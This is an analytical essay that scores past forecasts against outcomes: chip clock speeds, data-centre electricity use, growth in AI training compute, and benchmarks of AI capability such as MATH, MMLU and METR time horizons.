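In 2001 the semiconductor industry's planners projected that the fastest processors would run at almost 29 gigahertz in 2016. That year, a few specialised processors ran at about 5 gigahertz and most desktop processors at 3 or 4. Forecasters have also overestimated how much electricity data centres would use, and anyone who extended the 2018 trend in the computation used to train AI models would have overshot by far more. Computing did grow quickly throughout this period, so these forecasts were right to expect growth but expected too much of it.

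### The chip roadmap of 2001

A processor works in steps, and its clock speed is the number of steps it takes each second. The 29-gigahertz figure comes from ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* (2001), a fifteen-year outlook by 839 experts from chip makers, their suppliers and research institutes. Kahng (2002), who chaired the group responsible for chip design, gives the roadmap's clock speeds in *ITRS-2001 Overview*.

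| Year | Clock speed in the 2001 roadmap (GHz) |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 |
| 2004 | 4.0 |
| 2007 | 6.7 |
| 2010 | 11.5 |
| 2013 | 19.3 |
| 2016 | 28.8 |

The projection stayed close to actual clock speeds for three years. Intel was selling a 3.8-gigahertz processor by the end of 2004, but clock speeds almost stopped rising after that. If 5 gigahertz is taken as the actual speed in 2016, the projection's log error for that year is 1.75, a growth error of nearly 12 percentage points a year. The roadmap did worse than a no-change forecast of 1.7 gigahertz, which would have had a log error of −1.09.

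The roadmap's planners became more optimistic just before processor clock speeds stalled. According to Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001), the 1999 edition of the roadmap forecast 4.15 gigahertz for 2005. The 2001 edition raised this to 5.2 gigahertz.

The same document was remarkably accurate about transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. It predicted that high-performance processors would go from 89 million transistors per square centimetre in 2001 to 2,854 million in 2016. Rupp's *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* lists 15 billion transistors for Nvidia's GP100, a graphics chip from 2016. That chip covers about 6.1 square centimetres, so it has roughly 2,460 million transistors per square centimetre. A graphics chip is not quite the product the forecast covered, but by this rough comparison the predicted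 density was only 16% too high, even though the forecast called for a 32-fold increase.

### Why clock speeds stalled

For about three decades, engineers relied on a rule that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM published in 1974. If they reduced a transistor's dimensions and voltage by a factor of about 1.4, it switched 1.4 times as fast. The energy for each switch is proportional to the capacitance (how much charge the circuit stores per volt) times the square of the voltage, so it fell by a factor of 1.4 cubed, or about 2.8. Twice as many transistors fitted into the same area. The chip's power therefore changed by a factor of 2 × 1.4 × (1/2.8), or 1, so a chip with twice the transistors, running 1.4 times as fast, gave off no more heat than the old one.

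Dennard scaling ended when engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and the amount depends on its threshold voltage, the voltage at which it switches on. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains that this leakage grows about tenfold each time the threshold falls by 100 millivolts. When thresholds were around 800 millivolts, leakage was too small to matter. Lowering them to 300 millivolts would multiply it by 100,000. By about 2004, leakage was affecting the power use of whole chips, and engineers had to stop lowering thresholds and supply voltages at the old pace.

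| Change from one generation of chips to the next | While voltage falls | With constant voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Switching speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Energy per switch | × 0.35 | × 0.71 |
| Heat per unit of area | × 1 | × 2 |

Air can cool a processor that gives off up to about 130 watts, and the fastest chips were already near that limit. Their designers had been raising clock speeds faster than Dennard's rule allowed by giving the chip less work to do in each clock cycle. Heat was now doubling with each generation, so they could keep adding transistors only if they stopped raising the clock speed.

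The roadmap's planners had assumed that supply voltage would fall from 1.2 volts in 2001 to 0.4 in 2016. If it stays at 1 volt, each switch takes about six times as much energy as they planned for. In 2001 they recognised that designers could not keep cutting the work done in each step, so they dropped the old assumption that clock speeds double with every generation. But *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a retrospective on the roadmaps, finds that until 2007 the planners did not list the limit on a chip's power among the reasons for slower clock speeds.

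The clock forecast is therefore a case of an omitted driver. The planners knew that power was a problem, but their formula for clock speed left it out. Dennard's 1974 paper mentions that leakage does not scale, and Kahng's slides from 2002 call for a 25-fold improvement in power management by 2016.

The roadmap's forecasters then corrected the forecast too little. In *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap*, Kahng describes how the assumed growth rate fell from 17% a year to 8% in 2007 and later to 4%. The 2007 edition started from 4.7 gigahertz. At 8% a year, that would have reached 9.4 gigahertz in 2016, still almost twice the actual figure. American energy forecasters also corrected their forecasts only partially after the oil embargo.

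Chip makers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. The National Research Council reports that Intel's Pentium 4 was about six times as fast as its older i486 design would have been if built with the same technology, but used 23 times as much power. Several simple cores can therefore do more work per watt than one fast core, if programmers can divide the task among them. Neural network training divides up very well. Someone who measured computing power by clock speed would have concluded in 2010 that progress had nearly stopped, just before AI developers enormously increased their use of computation.

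### Targets that help to come true

The roadmap says that not all its numbers are predictions. It was written "in the spirit of a challenge", to ask what the industry would have to develop to keep up its past rate of progress. It marks in red the targets that nobody knew how to reach, and warns that reading every number as certain would be "a serious mistake". By this description, it is close to a normative scenario. However, its foreword also says that it predicts the industry's main trends, and the roadmap calls its figures best current estimates.

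Some readers ignored the warning. *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, a chart for one of Ray Kurzweil's books, credits the roadmap as the source of its "data" for 2001 to 2016.

A roadmap can help make its own forecasts come true because producing a new generation of chips takes many companies. A firm that builds machines for printing circuits needs to know when chip makers will want finer circuits, and it isn't profitable to be ready two years before the suppliers of chemicals and test equipment. A published date lets them all aim for the same year. Kahng adds that government agencies use the roadmap to decide which research to fund.

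Companies may also try to beat a published date. The 1994 roadmap assumed three years between chip generations, but the industry took two. In 2002 Kahng presented a forecast that the three-year pace was about to return, and added, "so we have said before". The roadmaps' contribution is hard to establish because transistor counts had been growing exponentially for decades before the first edition in 1992. Coordination could help the industry print smaller transistors on time, but it could not prevent them from leaking current.

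The wish to motivate people also biased the forecast. Kahng writes that when his group forecast in 2007 that clock speeds would grow 8% a year, the speeds of actual products were already visibly flattening. The group feared that a forecast of no growth would stall research that other kinds of chip needed. To keep the forecast chip within its power limit, the group assumed that the share of transistors switching at any moment would fall by 5% a year, which Kahng calls "magic".

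Forecasters also had a good reason for optimism, because earlier predictions that chips would stop improving had often been wrong. When asked in the retrospective whether the old projections were wishful thinking, Dennard replied that "betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game." Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, did hold, but forecasters were wrong to be as confident about clock speeds.

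### Half the grid for the internet

In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity, and that computers of all kinds used about 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that half the grid would power the digital economy within a decade.

Koomey and his colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that Huber and Mills's estimate of the internet's electricity use was about eight times too high. For example, Huber and Mills had assumed that a personal computer and its accessories draw about 1,000 watts, but a typical computer and screen drew closer to 150. The laboratory later estimated that making and running all office, network and telephone equipment used about 3% of American electricity.

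Much of this error therefore came from the starting value. Huber and Mills expected the share to grow from 13% to 50%, a factor of 3.8. Had they started from 3% and expected the same growth, they would have forecast about 12%, which would still have been too high.

The US Environmental Protection Agency began from a much better estimate. In 2007 it reported to Congress that American data centres had used about 61 terawatt-hours in 2006, and projected more than 100 for 2011 if current trends in efficiency continued. The laboratory's later work implies that the actual figure for 2011 was about 70, a log error of at least 0.36 after only five years. In 2011 Koomey attributed the lower use to the financial crisis, which had slowed purchases of servers, and to virtualisation, which lets one machine do the work of several that had mostly stood idle. The crisis was a discontinuity that the agency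 missed, and virtualisation was a driver that it either omitted or underestimated.

### When efficiency absorbed the growth

Worldwide projections were further off. Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler estimated in 2015 that data centres would use about 3,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, with a best case of about 1,100 and a worst case of about 7,900. Journalists repeated such figures widely and sometimes confused the units. Quartz's *How much energy do data centers really use?* cites a 2017 estimate that data centres could account for more than a fifth of the world's energy use by 2030. The estimate was probably a share of electricity, since a fifth of the world's energy use is roughly equal to all the electricity used today.

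In *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) estimated the energy used by data centres worldwide from the number and type of machines in operation. They found that the computing done in data centres grew by 550% between 2010 and 2018, while electricity use grew by only 6%, to 205 terawatt-hours, according to Axios' *Study: Data centers use less energy than expected* (2020).

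A short calculation shows why earlier forecasters could be so far off. Computing grew 6.5-fold in eight years, or by 26% a year. Electricity use rose by less than 1% a year, so the electricity needed for each unit of computing must have fallen by about 20% a year. Suppose a forecaster had known the growth in computing exactly but assumed that efficiency would improve by only 10% a year. Her forecast of electricity use would have grown by about 14% a year:

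| Yearly fall in electricity per unit of computing | Growth in electricity use | Electricity use in 2018 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (actual) | 1% a year | 205 |
| 10% | 14% a year | 540 |
| 5% | 20% a year | 840 |

Andrae and Edler expected growth of about 14% a year between 2010 and 2030. Electricity use depends on the small difference between two large rates, so a moderate error in either produces a very large error in the forecast.

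Data Center Knowledge's *Study: Data Centers Responsible for 1 Percent of All Electricity Consumed Worldwide* attributes part of the savings to banks, retailers and other firms moving their computing from their own old, inefficient sites to newer ones run by companies such as Amazon and Google. A company can make this move only once. Savings on cooling are also limited, because a data centre can't cut the electricity it uses for cooling below zero.

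The corrected total is an estimate. Aspen Global Change Institute's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020) notes that nobody compiles official statistics on data centres' energy use, for the world or for individual countries. According to *How much energy do data centers use?*, two research groups have produced the only credible models of the world total. Their figures for 2020 are 196 and 400 terawatt-hours, a log difference of 0.71. The lower figure comes from Masanet's team, which includes Koomey, who had argued against the high forecasts for twenty years.

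### The turn

The IEA now estimates that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and 485 in 2025, a rise of 17%. Anyone who had extended the slow growth of 2010–2018 from 205 terawatt-hours would have forecast about 214 for 2024, a log error of −0.66. That error is nearly twice the size of the Environmental Protection Agency's and in the opposite direction.

Part of the apparent turn may come from comparing different methods, since one of the two groups already put the total at 400 terawatt-hours in 2020. The American figures are more convincing because they all come from one laboratory, Lawrence Berkeley. Its estimates rise from 76 terawatt-hours in 2018 to 176 in 2023, mostly because of the powerful servers used for AI. American data centres therefore passed 100 terawatt-hours, the level the Environmental Protection Agency had projected for 2011, about a decade late.

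People who treated the flat years as proof that data centres would never need much more power also made an extrapolation error. Masanet and colleagues, by contrast, expected efficiency to hold back electricity use only in the near term, and thought the remaining savings could absorb roughly one more doubling of computing. At the pace of the 2010s that would take about three years, so their claim extended only to around 2021. Bren School's *Researchers have developed the most detailed model to date* reports that they warned industry and government against complacency. The Aspen review also mentioned in 2020 that AI might speed up the growth in demand.

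In 2025 the IEA projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030, which requires growth of 14% a year from the 2025 level, a little slower than the latest year's growth. The projection is also below Andrae and Edler's best case for 2030, so even their low figure may prove too high. For 2035 the IEA gave a range of 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours, depending on how quickly companies adopt AI and how efficient the equipment becomes.

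The IEA's previous forecast for data centres is a reason for caution because it was too high. In January 2024 the agency wrote that data centres and cryptocurrencies together could use more than 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2026, up from about 460 TWh in 2022. If data centres grow by 17% again, they will use about 570 TWh in 2026. Cryptocurrencies would then have to use more than 430 TWh, about four times the IEA's estimate for 2022, to reach that total. The agency's forecasts for solar power, by contrast, have been too low for two decades.

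### Carrying "AI and compute" forward to 2025

AI training accounts for part of the new demand. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012. Training compute grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that taught itself the board game Go.

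The OpenAI researchers saw reasons the trend could continue for several more years, and wrote that it would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop in the short term. They also wrote that past trends are not enough to predict how long a trend will last. They were describing a possibility that governments should prepare for, so the calculation below tests an extension of their trend line and is not a score for the researchers themselves.

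OpenAI's figures put AlphaGo Zero at about 1,740 petaflop/s-days, where one such unit is a million billion operations a second for a whole day. That is 1.5 × 10²³ operations. Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, appeared in July 2025, 93 months later. At 3.4 months each, that allows 27.4 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 170 million:

1.5 × 10²³ × 2^(93/3.4) ≈ 2.6 × 10³¹ operations.

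Epoch AI, a research group that keeps records of AI training runs, estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations. The trend forecast is roughly 50,000 times too high, with a log error of 10.9 and a growth error of 140 percentage points a year. OpenAI aimed to get each estimate right within a factor of two or three, so uncertainty about the starting point has little effect on this result. Training compute grew more than 3,000-fold over the period, but a no-change forecast would still have been closer, with a log error of −8.1.

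Growth had already fallen below the trend by 2020. OpenAI's own GPT-3, one of the largest models of that year, used about twice as much computation as AlphaGo Zero. Extending the trend would have given about 550 times as much.

Such a break was likely, given the figures in OpenAI's post. The largest training runs of 2018 used hardware that cost a few million dollars, and the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Going from $5 million to $1 trillion takes 17.6 doublings, or about five years at 3.4 months per doubling. By then, a single training run would have needed the world's entire yearly hardware budget. Falling chip prices would have delayed this by less than a year if they kept halving every two or three years. Within two months, Carey (2018) argued in a guest post for AI Impacts that experiments growing so fast would quickly become unaffordable.

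Starr's projection that electricity would take half of American energy use was also heading for a limit, but one decades beyond the forecast date. Here the trend would reach its limit well before 2025, so simple arithmetic in 2018 would have shown that it could not last until then and prevented the extrapolation error.

The short record was another warning sign, because OpenAI had between five and six years of data and the forecast reaches almost eight years ahead. Suppose the yearly growth of training compute normally varies by about a factor of two in either direction, which is a *K* of about 0.7. With five years of data, Farmer and Lafond's formula then gives a typical log error of about 3.1 after 7.75 years, or a factor of 22. The actual log error was three and a half times as large, which suggests that the underlying growth rate changed and that the error was not just bad luck.

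The choice of systems also mattered, because OpenAI's researchers picked results that used a lot of computation for their time, and AlphaGo Zero was extreme even among those. A later analysis with more systems, described in *Comparison to OpenAI’s AI and Compute*, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for 2012–2022. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that the training compute of the models using the most grew fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months. Working back from Grok 4 at that rate gives about 2 × 10²¹ operations for late 2017. AlphaGo Zero used almost eighty times as much, so any forecast that started from it would have been much too high, even with the right growth rate.

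### The inputs of the biological anchors report

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy circulated a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, that tried to estimate when AI could transform the economy. She used comparisons with biology, such as the number of operations a human brain performs, to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system. To estimate when someone could afford that much, she forecast how much computation a dollar would buy, how much a developer would spend on one training run, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount needed.

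Unlike a reader of OpenAI's chart, Cotra forecast prices and spending separately. She assumed that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020 and that this would double every 2.5 years, which gives 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025. She also assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million, which makes it possible to score both inputs:

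| Input for 2025 | Cotra's assumption | Estimate for Grok 4 | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁸ | −0.92 |
| Cost of the training run | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | +0.69 |
| Training compute | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | −0.22 |

Cotra's assumptions imply training compute only 20% below the estimate for Grok 4. That is very accurate for a five-year forecast of a quantity that had grown so erratically. The accuracy was partly luck, because computation became cheaper than she assumed but the developer spent less, and the two errors mostly cancel. The size of each error is less certain than their combined effect, because estimates of a training run's cost depend on how one counts the hardware.

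Her assumption about algorithms was much further off. She assumed the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that for language models it had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over five years, training becomes four times as efficient with a halving time of 2.5 years and about 180 times as efficient with a halving time of eight months, which gives a log error of −3.8. Even at the slow end of Epoch's range, it becomes nearly 20 times as efficient.

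Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, therefore grew far more than Cotra assumed, although she was nearly right about training compute. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected in 2021 that comparisons with the brain are little help in predicting when AI will arrive, because future designs will use computation in quite different ways. The size of Cotra's error about algorithms gives his objection some support. But her model included algorithmic progress, and readers who disagreed with her rate could substitute their own and see how the answer changed. In 2022 she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040.

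### How far training runs can grow by 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* addresses the question that OpenAI's chart left open. It estimates the largest training run that each of four possible bottlenecks would allow by the end of the decade.

| Bottleneck | Largest training run by 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Production of AI chips | 9 × 10²⁹ |
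| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Delays as chips exchange information | 3 × 10³¹ |

Power is the tightest limit, so the study concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible. Starting from Grok 4, training compute has to triple each year to reach that level by the end of 2030. If it grew fivefold each year, it would reach 3.5 × 10³⁰, about seventeen times what the power supply would allow. Epoch's estimates therefore imply that the recent growth in the largest runs has to slow before 2030. Each limit is uncertain by a factor of several in either direction, which could move the date of the slowdown by a year or two.

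This forecast covers what developers could do, not whether they will spend the hundreds of billions of dollars on equipment that a run of that size would need. It also depends on the same power stations as the IEA's forecast. Epoch expected one location to supply at most 5 gigawatts by 2030. A site drawing that much all year would use 44 terawatt-hours, almost 5% of the IEA's projection for all the world's data centres.

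### What training compute now measures

Forecasters care about training compute mainly because models trained with more of it have tended to be better. That link weakened around 2024. Each whole-numbered GPT model from OpenAI had used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for its main training phase if that pattern had continued, but according to Epoch AI, GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

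Developers first pre-train a language model to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, then refine it for particular kinds of task in post-training. Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. Then they found ways to train models to reason through a problem step by step, and extra post-training began to improve models a lot.

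Epoch AI uses rough costs to illustrate how newer post-training methods can reduce the compute needed to train a model. In its example, a model requires $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of older-style post-training. With the newer methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training give equal performance. Total cost falls from $202 million to $22 million, and training compute falls about ninefold. A forecaster who judged progress by training compute alone would have recorded a large decline.

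Reasoning models also need more computation each time someone uses them. A model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) needs about 200 billion operations for each token, a word or piece of a word, that it writes. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 10¹⁴ operations. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about a hundred times as many. The figure for training compute doesn't include any of these operations.

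The figure also omits other computation. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computation in 2024 went into experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers. The company's spending on computation for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more computation in total to develop than GPT-4.5. Developers also use large models to write training material for smaller ones, and it is unclear whether the computation used to train the large model should count towards the small one's total.

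Forecasters now have to say whether they are predicting the training compute of the largest run or of the best model. Epoch AI notes that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing fivefold a year, which would be a 56-fold increase in the two and a half years after GPT-4. Yet most of the best models released in that time used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. Forecasts of the two quantities would both have started from GPT-4 in 2023 and ended almost twentyfold apart.

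Clock speed went through a similar change after 2004, when it stopped being a good guide to how much work a chip could do. Unlike clock speed, training compute may become informative again. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5 had. It reasoned that post-training compute had been growing so fast, perhaps tenfold every four months, that it would soon take up a large share of the budget. Further growth would then require larger training runs. OpenAI has since begun releasing a GPT-6 model, but checking the prediction requires a reliable estimate of its training compute.

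### The errors on one scale

An error of a factor of 50,000 looks like a different kind of failure from an energy forecast that was twice too high. The difference is smaller when one divides each growth error by the growth that the forecaster expected:

| Forecast | Main error type | Expected growth (points a year) | Growth error (points a year) | Error as a share of expected growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
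| American energy use in 2000, by Dupree and West | Missed discontinuity | 3.5 | +2.4 | 68% |
| Clock speed in 2016, in the 2001 roadmap | Omitted driver | 18.9 | +11.7 | 62% |
| Transistor density in 2016, in the 2001 roadmap | Small miss | 23.1 | +1.0 | 4% |
| American data centres in 2011, by the Environmental Protection Agency | Omitted driver | 9.9 | +7.1 | 72% |
| Training compute in 2025, from OpenAI's trend | Extrapolation | 245 | +140 | 57% |

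In each of the four large misses, between a quarter and a half of the expected growth happened. These are well-known failures, so we can't use them to estimate how often such forecasts fail, and the transistor density row shows that a fast trend can continue for fifteen years. But judged by the share of expected growth that happened, extending OpenAI's trend was no worse a guess than Dupree and West's. It missed by a factor of 50,000 because training compute was expected to grow about seventy times as fast as energy use.

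## Forecasts of AI capability against results

Training compute is measured in arithmetic operations, but AI capability has no agreed unit. Forecasters therefore predict substitutes such as test scores, the length of task a system can manage, or the year machines will match people. Since 2021, forecasts of test scores have mostly been too low. People who named a year for human-level machines have so far mostly been too early.

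### The first predictions of human-level machines

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would bring about an explosive development in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than the date he gave in 1962.

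Muehlhauser (2016) read many early AI predictions in their original context for Open Philanthropy. He found that the early optimism was real but that later writers often exaggerate it. Simon's best-known claim, from 1960, is that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same passage, he expected people to keep an advantage in work on rough ground, some unfamiliar problems and face-to-face service. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contains obvious errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later endorsed an estimate of four to 400 years, which hardly any outcome could contradict.

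A survey from 1972 is better evidence than the famous quotations because it includes people who did not want to make public predictions. Of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later. No machine had reached that level by 2022, so nearly six in ten gave dates that were too early.

Some early researchers thought a program that could play great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence, using one test as a substitute for everything else people can do. The engineer Claude Shannon pointed out in 1961 that computers found long calculations easy but had unusual difficulty with pattern recognition and judgment. In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a fuller case against the methods of the time, and Muehlhauser judges that he was largely right for roughly the right reasons.

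This history does not show that AI forecasters always promise too much. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of a collection of 65 published forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who met in the 1990s, and the people one writer interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Only three date from 1971 to 1992. The excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. Senior researchers were already warning one another in 1984 that expectations had become too high.

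### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts and its academic partners have repeatedly asked researchers when machines will be able to do particular tasks, and some of the forecast dates have now arrived. In the 2016 survey, which 352 researchers answered, the median forecast for when AI could write a good high-school essay was 2026. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023.

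This forecast was three to four years late. Under the rule that Fye and colleagues used for technology forecasts, it still counts as correct if the event came no more than 30% of the lead time early or late, which here means from 2023 to 2029. The forecast is correct if GPT-4 was the first model to write good enough essays, but it misses the window by about a month if ChatGPT's essays were already good enough.

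The same researchers were too optimistic about a physical task. Their median forecast was that a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but no robot could do it then.

The researchers' dates for when machines will outperform people at every task are too far in the future to score, but they are unstable. The median was about 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Some of that shift may be a sensible response to evidence, but its size also suggests that the earlier date was poorly supported.

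### Scoring a percentage

Most of the recent forecasts are about benchmarks, where the result is the percentage of problems solved. The log error works badly here because a score can't exceed 100%. If someone forecasts 98% and the outcome is 90%, the log error is only 0.09, even though the system made five times as many mistakes as forecast.

The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), have no such ceiling. An auditor can therefore use

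log-odds error = ln(*F*/(1 − *F*)) − ln(*A*/(1 − *A*)),

where *F* is the forecast score and *A* the actual one. As with the log error, a negative value means that the forecast was too low. In the example the error is +1.7, so the forecaster overestimated the odds of solving a problem about 5.4 times.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of what the best scores on four AI benchmarks would be at the end of June in each of the next four years. He used Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities, and each question had a $5,000 prize pool. The two main benchmarks were MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics contests, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level.

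The forecasters expected the score on MATH to rise from 6.9% at the start of the contest to 12.7% in June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported an actual score of 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 68%. Both results fell in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on a video-recognition benchmark, but slower on recognising images altered to fool the system.

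A new record of 50.3% on MATH came out on the day the forecasts fell due, up from about 7%. If Steinhardt had chosen the day before, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of too low. A record score can stay flat for a year and then jump, so the result on one date is weak evidence of whether forecasters understood the pace of progress. Here, though, later results support the original verdict that they underestimated it, because they had not expected scores above 50% until 2025.

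Hypermind's website limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which is one excuse for their errors. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores in 2026, with no limit on their ranges. The June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast.

Some forecasters did better in the second round. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares the results for June 2023 with forecasts from the previous summer, including Steinhardt's own. MATH accuracy reached 69.6%, the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th percentile. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that just combining two already published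 methods would give about 74%.

Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had correctly expected larger models to help on both benchmarks, but forgot that developers would also train them on more data. For MATH, he had not considered that the next record might come from a system with less mathematical training than the last. Success on only two benchmarks is weak evidence of skill, but because he had written down the causes he expected, he could learn from his reasoning as well as from the final numbers.

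### The 2025 survey and the expert panel

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, began collecting forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the answers of 421 people. They were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%.

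The forecasters' median predictions of test scores were fairly accurate. The predictions were almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and RE-Bench, in which systems try to improve machine-learning code. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity puzzles, the forecasters expected 62% and the result was 82%. Some had not looked at the existing trend, and others thought AI companies would prefer not to publish a high score that suggested their models could hack.

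OpenAI announced a model called o3 around the time the survey opened, and it raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The organisers later added such results to the information they gave respondents, which helped the forecasters, though some had already answered.

The Forecasting Research Institute polls a more varied group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests. In late 2025 the institute asked the panel about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the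 survey closed, about five years early.

The miss is real, but it is based on a very small test. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, so a score of 33% means five were solved. Before that, the four best models had each solved one, for three different problems in total. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about 5% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation but can't be ruled out. Luck would not change the official result, because the question is about the best score anyone achieves.

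| Forecasters | Benchmark and date | Forecast | Outcome | Log-odds error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | −1.9 |
| Hypermind, 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 68% | −0.5 |
| AI Digest survey | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | −1.0 |
| AI Digest survey | OSWorld (computer use), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | −0.6 |
| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | 0.0 |
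| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified (software repair), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | +0.5 |
| LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), end of 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | −1.1 or lower |

Five of these seven forecasts were too low, one was almost exact and one was too high. The forecasts are not independent, because one better model raises scores on several tests at once. The institute also found that both experts and superforecasters in its 2022 tournament had underestimated test scores.

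### A worked example with METR's time horizons

METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon by timing skilled people on a set of software tasks, having the model attempt the same tasks, and fitting a curve of the model's success rate against how long each task took people. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

In a 2025 paper, METR's researchers found that this measure had been doubling every 207 days since 2019. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, so the trend forecast for it is

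60 × 2^(346/207) ≈ 190 minutes.

METR measured 11 hours and 59 minutes (719 minutes), nearly four times the forecast. The log error is −1.3, which over slightly less than a year is a growth error of about −140 percentage points a year. Extending OpenAI's 2018 trend in training compute gives a growth error of the same size with the opposite sign, although that forecast ran for almost eight years.

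Each end of this comparison is a single model, and either could be unusual for its time. Two other models show that the miss doesn't depend on Opus 4.6 alone. The measured values for these two come from the table METR published in January 2026 in *Time Horizon 1.1*:

| Model | Days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Trend forecast (minutes) | Measured (minutes) | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 164 | 104 | 214 | −0.7 |
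| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 150 | 320 | −0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 346 | 190 | 719 | −1.3 |

The measurements are also imprecise. METR has few tasks that take a person more than several hours, so its confidence intervals for the strongest models are very wide. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 were half the measured one, the forecast would still be too low by a factor of 1.9.

The 719-minute figure for Opus 4.6 includes a correction METR made to its method in March 2026, but the 60-minute starting value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet does not. The correction lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. Lowering the starting value by the full 20% would reduce the forecast to about 150 minutes and make the miss larger, so the correction can't explain it.

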